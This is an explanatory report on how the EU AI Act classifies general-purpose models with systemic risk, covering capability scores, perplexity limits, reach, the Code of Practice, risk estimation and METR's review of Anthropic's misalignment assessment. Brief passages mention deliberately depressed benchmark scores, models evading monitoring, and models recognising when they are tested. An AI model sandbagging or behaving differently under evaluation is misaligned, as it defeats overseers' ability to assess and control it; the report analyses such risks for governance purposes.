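For a decision under point (b), the Commission must take into account the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used, or a stand-in such as cost or energy;
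- the model's types of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences;
- its benchmark results, the number of tasks it can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU's internal market;
- its number of registered end-users.

Annex XIII does not weight these criteria and sets a threshold only for reach, so the Commission has wide discretion. In its advice on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation, so it could designate a model with modest training compute that works for hours without supervision. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation so far.

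### Building a capability score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a possible test for point (a). The test combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares that score with a reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether it would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51. Their paper is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, alongside the one on compute by Erben and colleagues.

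The regulator first chooses the benchmarks. Each should be public, widely accepted and cheap to run, which the study puts at roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's time. Each should also measure general ability or add a skill that the others miss. The suggested basket has six:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
- GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions on which o1 did so much better than GPT-4o;
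- the hardest level of the MATH competition problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises;
- parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine learning tasks.

Next, the regulator tests many models and puts the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Principal components analysis uses this pattern to find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns that varies most between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this component as general capability.

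A small example with invented scores shows the arithmetic:

| Model | Science | Coding | Standardised science | Standardised coding | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 60% | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.70 |
| B | 48% | 60% | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.85 |
| C | 52% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| D | 64% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.70 |

The average is 50% in science and 70% in coding, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 10 points in both. To standardise a result, the regulator subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. With just two benchmarks that rise together, the first component always weights them equally:

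score = (standardised science + standardised coding) / √2

In this example, the score captures 90% of the variation between the models. Suppose the regulator picks model C as its reference, which sets the threshold at 0.85. A new model that gets 60% in science and 70% in coding has standardised results of 1.0 and 0, so its score is 0.71, which is below the threshold even though it beats model C in science.

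Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the same procedure on 33 real models and the first four benchmarks in their basket. With results written as fractions, the score is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights differ mainly because results are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. After standardisation, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. The first component captures 69% of the variation between models, so the score omits nearly a third of it.

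The study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an illustrative reference, though it adds that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Eight other models score higher than GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, although its training compute was almost four times the EU's threshold. The Act presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities, but a capability threshold set at GPT-4o's score would exclude it.

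### How far to trust the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when some of the data are removed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. When they removed any one of the four benchmarks, tau between the new and original rankings was at least 0.91. Even when they kept only three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81.

This is good evidence that the method gives a stable overall ranking, but a regulator needs to know whether a particular model is above or below a threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it above. Ordinary variation between test runs could change how a model that close to the threshold is classified.

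Faulty testing can cause much bigger errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. The study acknowledges this and describes its data as a proof of concept. A provider could also produce a low score on purpose, for example by training a model to fail or giving it poor tools. The study proposes banning training on the test questions and letting the regulator's result override the provider's. It also argues that companies want high scores to attract customers. This seems right for well-known benchmarks, but less so for hidden ones that never appear in advertising.

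To save money, the study suggests ending testing early when a model does badly, for example when it scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. This could exclude a strong specialist model. A hypothetical model with 60% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and 95% on the other two benchmarks would have a combined score of 2.34, far above GPT-4o's, but its testing would end after MMLU-Pro. The 65% threshold is only illustrative, and a regulator could set it lower, but more weak models would then need further testing.

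The score is also a weak indicator of particular dangers. A model can be average at science and coding and still give detailed, accurate answers about pathogens, which is why companies run separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

### When every leading model scores near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models can barely improve their scores on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat one as saturated, and replace it, once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. If the answer key contains errors, no model can reach 100%, so the regulator could set the maximum lower.

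The study's own benchmarks were already close to this point. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, and the study warned that HumanEval might no longer separate leading models. Models have improved a lot since then. An essay reposted by 53AI reports that AI systems passed a benchmark on reproducing research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what the evaluation group METR could measure without new tasks. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete.

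Benchmark saturation shrinks the differences between models' scores. In the four-benchmark equation, o3-mini and GPT-4o differ by 2.1. A model with 97% on every benchmark and one with 99% would differ by only 0.2, even if users found the second far more useful. If the regulator used one of them as its reference, a few careless mistakes on the benchmarks could determine whether the other counted as having high-impact capabilities.

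Replacing the benchmarks restores the differences, but it also changes the scale. A score of 0.99 is meaningful only relative to the benchmarks and models in the original table. After each replacement, the regulator would have to retest the reference model and many others, some of which may no longer be available.

Item response theory, a technique from educational testing, offers a way around this. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected result depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. In the simplest version:

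expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability is 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%. A model 4 units above should score 98%, and one 6 units above should score 99.8%. The last two scores are almost the same, although those models differ in ability by as much as the first two. A harder benchmark would separate their scores again.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of benchmarks, so not every model has to take every test. A regulator could therefore replace old tests without changing its reference score, provided that some models had taken both the old and the new ones.

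The reference model would still need regular updates. The best score on the index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI estimates the trend at about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the leading models would move about eight points further from the reference between the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend.

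### Perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that has no fixed set of questions to saturate. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the model's average error per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

T is the number of tokens, and p(t) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

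On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), describes them as results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

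On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The common measure would be perplexity, which they describe as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

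Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that perplexity measures only pre-training and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), which compare perplexity with Anthropic's overall capability score:

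| Model | Capability score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1's |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower (better) than o3's |
| o3 | 149 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5's |

A limit based on perplexity would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

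Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the measure. At almost no cost, a developer might change its training so that the model predicts text worse but remains just as useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Such manipulation is a harder problem than deliberate failure on benchmarks, because a company doesn't need a good perplexity score to sell its products.

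The third objection is that limiting pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

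Companies would also have to agree on units, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 104. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65. The second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would favour Anthropic's models. Measuring the error per character would solve this, as long as everyone also uses the same test text.

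Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for their different tokenizers. Among models with the same perplexity, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the overall rate for the best open-weight reasoning models. The uncertainty is large, from 35% to 75%, and the leading companies' private models may behave differently. If the result holds for them, a strict perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

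OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan's additions could be among those other measurements. Both proposals are for voluntary limits, not legal classification, but the Commission would run into the same problems if it added perplexity to the indicators under Article 51. Perplexity would be useful for an early look at a model that has finished pre-training, but a capability score is closer to what users will get from a finished product.

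### ESM3 and the meaning of generality

Before asking whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission must establish that it is a GPAI model. This requirement excludes some specialised models that might be dangerous. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A scientist supplies what is known about a protein, the model fills in the rest, and the scientist can repeat the process to design proteins that do not exist in nature.

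The European Commission's guidelines apply their 10²³ FLOP criterion only to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The stated reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the criterion excludes ESM3, which generates proteins, and they regard this as a mistake.

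Annex XIII of the EU AI Act names biological sequences as a relevant type of input or output, so the legislators evidently had biological risks in mind. But the annex only helps the Commission designate general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk, so it doesn't help with a model that doesn't count as general-purpose in the first place. Its wording also fits a chatbot that has learned to read genetic sequences, so it doesn't prove that the legislators meant to cover models that work only with biological sequences.

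Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. They judged this from the model's documentation, not from experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them.

The paper also appears to contain an error about compute. It gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and 771 billion tokens of training data. The usual formula of six operations per parameter and token gives a very different result. If all three versions learned from the same amount of data, the estimates are:

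| Version | Access | Estimated training compute | Against 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Anyone can download it | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6% |
| 7 billion | Through the company's interface | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP | 32% |
| 98 billion | Through the company's interface | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.5 times |

The published figure is about 165 times the estimate for the smallest version but only 2.4 times the estimate for the largest. It is therefore probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and may have been trained on its data more than once.

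Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines. That would probably bring in the largest version, which already has safety filters and which users can reach only through the company. It would not by itself bring in the version that worries them most, which anyone can download, because that version is far below 10²³ FLOP. The Commission could still include this smaller version after assessing it individually, since the compute criterion is only indicative and a recital of the Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

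Their other remedies include a broader reading of "generality" and an amendment that would let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longer but address the problem more directly, since the danger of a protein-design model does not depend on how many other things it can do. ESM3 is in some ways easier to assess with traditional methods than a chatbot, because its developer knows roughly who uses it and for what, and can ask biologists how someone might misuse it. Yet Annex III does not list protein design as a high-risk use either, so the Act has no obvious place for a model that is both narrow and potentially dangerous.

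### Reach

A model does not need to be advanced to cause large-scale harm. Suppose that 100 million people each ask a modest chatbot ten health questions a year, and that one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The chatbot would give a million dangerous answers a year. If a million people each ask a leading model the same number of questions, and one answer in 5,000 is dangerously wrong, it would give 2,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator might care about how many people use a model as well as what it can do.

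Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is a reason for the Commission to consider designating the model as having systemic risk, along with the other criteria, but designation is not automatic. The Act sets no corresponding number for individual users.

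The number of business accounts is a rough measure of a model's reach, because a bank that uses a model to answer 20 million customers counts as one business user, while 10,000 small shops that use a model to write product descriptions are enough to meet the business-user threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model, through its own interface or through software that connects to it. Providers whose numbers passed a reporting threshold would send the figures to the regulator, which would decide how much reach should trigger closer assessment.

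The study focuses particularly on bias, which can become a systemic risk when many people use the same model, even if that model is far less capable than the leading ones. A slight preference for one political party hardly matters in a model with 1,000 users, but it could matter a great deal in one that a third of voters consult before an election, and no test of general capability would reveal the bias.

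Counting direct users misses some of the people at risk. Job applicants may lose an interview because of a model that processed their CVs, even though they never interact with it. Providers also cannot count the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers. User numbers are available only after release, whereas a company can estimate compute in advance and test capability before launch. Reach is therefore better suited to deciding which existing models to reassess.

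The Act's definition of systemic risk also creates a legal difficulty. Because it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, the provider of a less capable but popular model could argue that the risks arising from its popularity fall outside the definition. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) mentions an equivalent "impact" separately from capabilities, and that listing reach and user numbers in Annex XIII would serve little purpose if they could never affect classification. Even if the Commission's argument succeeds, the resulting duties, such as protecting the model against theft, suit an advanced model better than a popular one with biased answers.

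## From a measured capability to an estimate of risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes how to do this. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and may comply with the Act in another way. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

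Under the Code, assessors follow much the same steps as they would for a machine or a medicine, but they start from a list of large harms instead of a list of uses. For each harm, they work back to the abilities a model would need to contribute to it. This avoids the problem that stopped hazard analysis of a general assistant. But tests measure what a model can do, and someone still has to estimate the probability of harm from the results.

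### The procedure in the Code of Practice

The provider first writes a framework, a standing plan for assessing its models and acting on the results. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. METR (2025) has published a free template based largely on the Code.

The assessment itself begins with identifying risks. Every provider must examine four:

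- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

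The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes many risks. Providers have to consider discrimination, for example, but a provider could argue that unfair CV ranking isn't specific to the most advanced models, because small models discriminate too. This procedure would then give little protection to the job applicants in the warehouse example.

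For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and then analyses them. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. It also builds a risk model (a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm), estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and keeps monitoring after release.

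Under the Code, testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant criminals could, for instance by giving it tools or more inference compute. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the provider searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

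The Code sets demanding rules for measuring a model but much looser ones for estimating risk from those measurements. A provider may give its estimate as a probability distribution, a grid or a single word such as "moderate". It must use state-of-the-art methods, but the field is young, so this requirement may not rule out much.

Next, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify the tiers and add a safety margin, since tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The EU sets no tiers, so the provider judges how much risk is tolerable, although the Commission's AI Office can read its reasons.

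If the risks are too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process from risk identification. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

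Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. It may send the report up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the office agrees that the provider is acting in good faith. The report gives the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, and the provider must report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten.

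### Capability thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of this kind before the Code existed. The Code's tiers resemble their capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety advocacy group, compared the Code with the frameworks in force in November 2025, including OpenAI's version of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

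OpenAI's framework had two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model was High if it gave a novice trying to create a known threat meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind called its thresholds critical capability levels. Its level for weapons referred to the additional expected harm from a model's help, so it was already partly a risk threshold.

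Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A lower threshold covers such weapons that already exist. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this lower threshold, according to the model's September system card. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons.

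Set beside the Code's four specified risks, the company documents cover different ground. The Anthropic column lists the threats analysed in its August report.

| Risk in the Code | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Loss of control | Misaligned models, automated AI research | AI self-improvement | Automated AI research, reasoning that could undermine human control |
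| Cyber offence | No separate threat | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No separate threat | No | Yes |

All three companies signed the Code, so for the EU they need measurable tiers for all four risks, in whichever document they choose. Their levels also differ in ways the table doesn't show. "Meaningful help to a novice" and "additional expected harm at a severe scale" could describe the same model or two quite different ones, and there is no shared test to determine which.

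### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold gives no direct estimate of how often people will be hurt.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting about risk tiers, argues for estimating AI risk quantitatively, as nuclear and aviation engineers already do for their systems. The public can learn from such estimates what risk a system poses, instead of only whether it has a hazardous ability. The estimates also show how much each safeguard helps. Where quantitative estimates aren't feasible, the report recommends systematic qualitative modelling.

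For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for existing chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The models were no more capable than before, but the risk had changed because a safeguard had been weaker than the company thought. A threshold based only on capability would have missed this change.

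In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on a NIST draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make the final decision to deploy a model by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They want NIST to refer to thresholds more broadly, including capability thresholds, which they define by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards. That definition would cover Anthropic's classifier problem if somebody kept checking the safeguards.

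The practical argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test a model's abilities before release, but can't reliably estimate the probability of an attack, which depends on people it doesn't know. A company that wants to release a model can also lower its estimate of the number of attackers, and outsiders can't easily prove that estimate wrong.

A company or government could combine capability thresholds with risk estimates by first deciding how much harm is tolerable, then using a risk model to work out which level of ability would exceed that limit without extra safeguards. Testers would only have to check for that level of ability. This is probably the best use of both, but the capability threshold would be only as good as the risk model behind it. The Code does not specify how the two should relate. Its tiers must refer to capabilities and may include risk estimates, while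 a separate measure requires an estimate of probability and severity in every case.

### A worked estimate

A very simple risk model for misuse has three factors:

added expected harm = attempts × added chance of success × damage

Attempts are the number of people or groups each year who seriously try to cause the harm with the model's help. The added chance of success is their chance of succeeding with the model minus their chance without it. Damage is the harm one successful attempt causes.

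Take a model that might help someone cause a disease outbreak. All the figures here are invented. The assessor's best guess is 10 attempts a year, an added chance of success of 0.1%, and 10,000 deaths per success:

10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 added expected deaths a year

The assessor thinks the number of attempts could be ten times higher or lower, and the added chance of success five times higher or lower:

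| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Added chance of success | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Added expected deaths a year | 2 | 100 | 5,000 |

With the damage from an outbreak held fixed, the upper bound is 2,500 times the lower one (10 × 10 × 5 × 5). If the damage were also uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the upper bound would be 250,000 times the lower one.

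This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because both guesses are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The combined range then extends either way by a factor of:

10^√((log₁₀ 10)² + (log₁₀ 5)²) ≈ 17

That gives roughly 6 to 1,700 deaths a year. This 275-fold range is much narrower, but if the company's limit were 50 deaths, the model could still fall well below or far above it.

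Even if capability tests established the added chance of success exactly, the bounds would still be 100-fold apart, because the number of attempts would be as uncertain as before. If only the number of attempts were known exactly, the bounds would be 25-fold apart. Capability tests therefore address the smaller of the two uncertainties in this example. Information about attempts would have to come from other sources, such as police, intelligence agencies or records of banned accounts.

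Even so, the model is useful for comparing safeguards. If vetting users prevented nine in ten attempts, the result would fall by a factor of ten in every column, whether the true starting point was 2 deaths or 5,000. Assessors can be fairly confident about this ratio even when they are very unsure of the total. The same reasoning works poorly for loss of control, where there may be no human attacker and nobody knows what to count as an attempt.

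### Borrowing from nuclear safety

Engineers in other industries have estimated the risk of very rare events using probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. They break an accident into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each. At a nuclear plant, analysts might estimate how often a pipe breaks, how often the backup pump then fails to start, and how often the operators fail to notice. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of core damage, even if it has never happened at that plant.

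*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is harder to apply to AI. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour changes with fine-tuning and new releases. A capable model may also fail in a way that no analyst included in the diagram.

In their version, assessors go systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, instead of picking the hazards people usually mention. They trace pathways forward from an ability to possible harms, and back from a harm to the abilities that could cause it. They estimate probability and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no accident record from which to calculate exact figures. They write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the estimates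 into a report card.

In the outbreak example, an assessor using bands would put the added chance of success at around one in 1,000 and explain why. Another assessor could challenge that explanation more easily than a bare rating of "moderate". Bands also avoid false precision, but they don't make the underlying guess any better. There have been too few AI disasters to check whether events rated as one in 1,000 happen about that often, whereas nuclear engineers can at least check their figures for pumps.

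### Added compared with what?

The second factor in the formula is an *added* chance, so it measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could do without it. A chatbot that explains a poison described in every library may add no risk. To measure marginal risk, an assessor must first choose a baseline, and that choice can completely change the result.

OpenAI's 2025 framework compared models with the tools available in 2021, before most people had access to a capable chatbot. The baseline could instead be today's internet, including other companies' models. Against that baseline, each model adds little if competing models already give similar help.

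A moving baseline can hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points over the one before. Each increase looks almost harmless, but with the fifth model the attacker's chance is 0.25 points higher than before the first. Measuring from a fixed baseline would show the total, but it would also blame the fifth developer for help that people could already get from the other four models. A regulator deciding whether society faces too much risk should probably use the fixed baseline, while one deciding whether to withdraw a single model needs the current baseline.

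The Code contains elements of both approaches. Providers may do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must have no materially different risk scenario and no higher scores on light benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been through the full process or have gone on sale before the chapter appeared in July 2025. This makes it harder for a company to compare each model only with its immediate predecessor. But the exemption from security duties uses a moving baseline, because every strong model released for download raises the level below which other companies can skip those duties.

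### Novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the worry about biological weapons comes from tests in which leading models outperform experts on questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. These tests show that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a person with no training could act on its answers in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose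 their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured liquids, kept human cells alive, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. The main outcome was success at the middle three tasks. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

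| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

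This doesn't prove that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do count against very large effects, at least for novices like these. They are also a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger, since the models had been chosen for their strong scores in biology. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice may be unable to spot.

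The internet-only group provides a baseline for marginal risk, and the results can illustrate the formula. In the statistical model for the three core tasks, AI multiplied the chance of completing the sequence by an estimated 1.32, which would add about 2 percentage points to the internet-only group's 6.6%. The interval around the estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, equivalent to a change of −2 to +9 points, so the sign of the second factor remains uncertain even after a large, careful experiment.

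The trial's result does not measure the added chance of a successful attack. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and treated the tasks separately, while an attacker would have to find equipment, get hold of a dangerous agent and avoid being caught. The result also provides no information about how many people would attempt an attack.

The main limit is that a trial like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, so the models it tested are out of date by the time it appears. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 arriving partway through, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. To inform a decision about a model due for release next month, an assessor has to extrapolate from results on older models.

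### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers February to July 2026, is an example of a company's own risk estimate. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, in high-stakes settings such as Anthropic's own research. Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It states most of these probabilities in words rather than numbers and rates the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

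Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

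METR reached this verdict using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because the argument that a model can't do much damage gets weaker with every release, whereas an argument from good safeguards could survive an improvement in ability. Limited ability is also getting harder to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test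 is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

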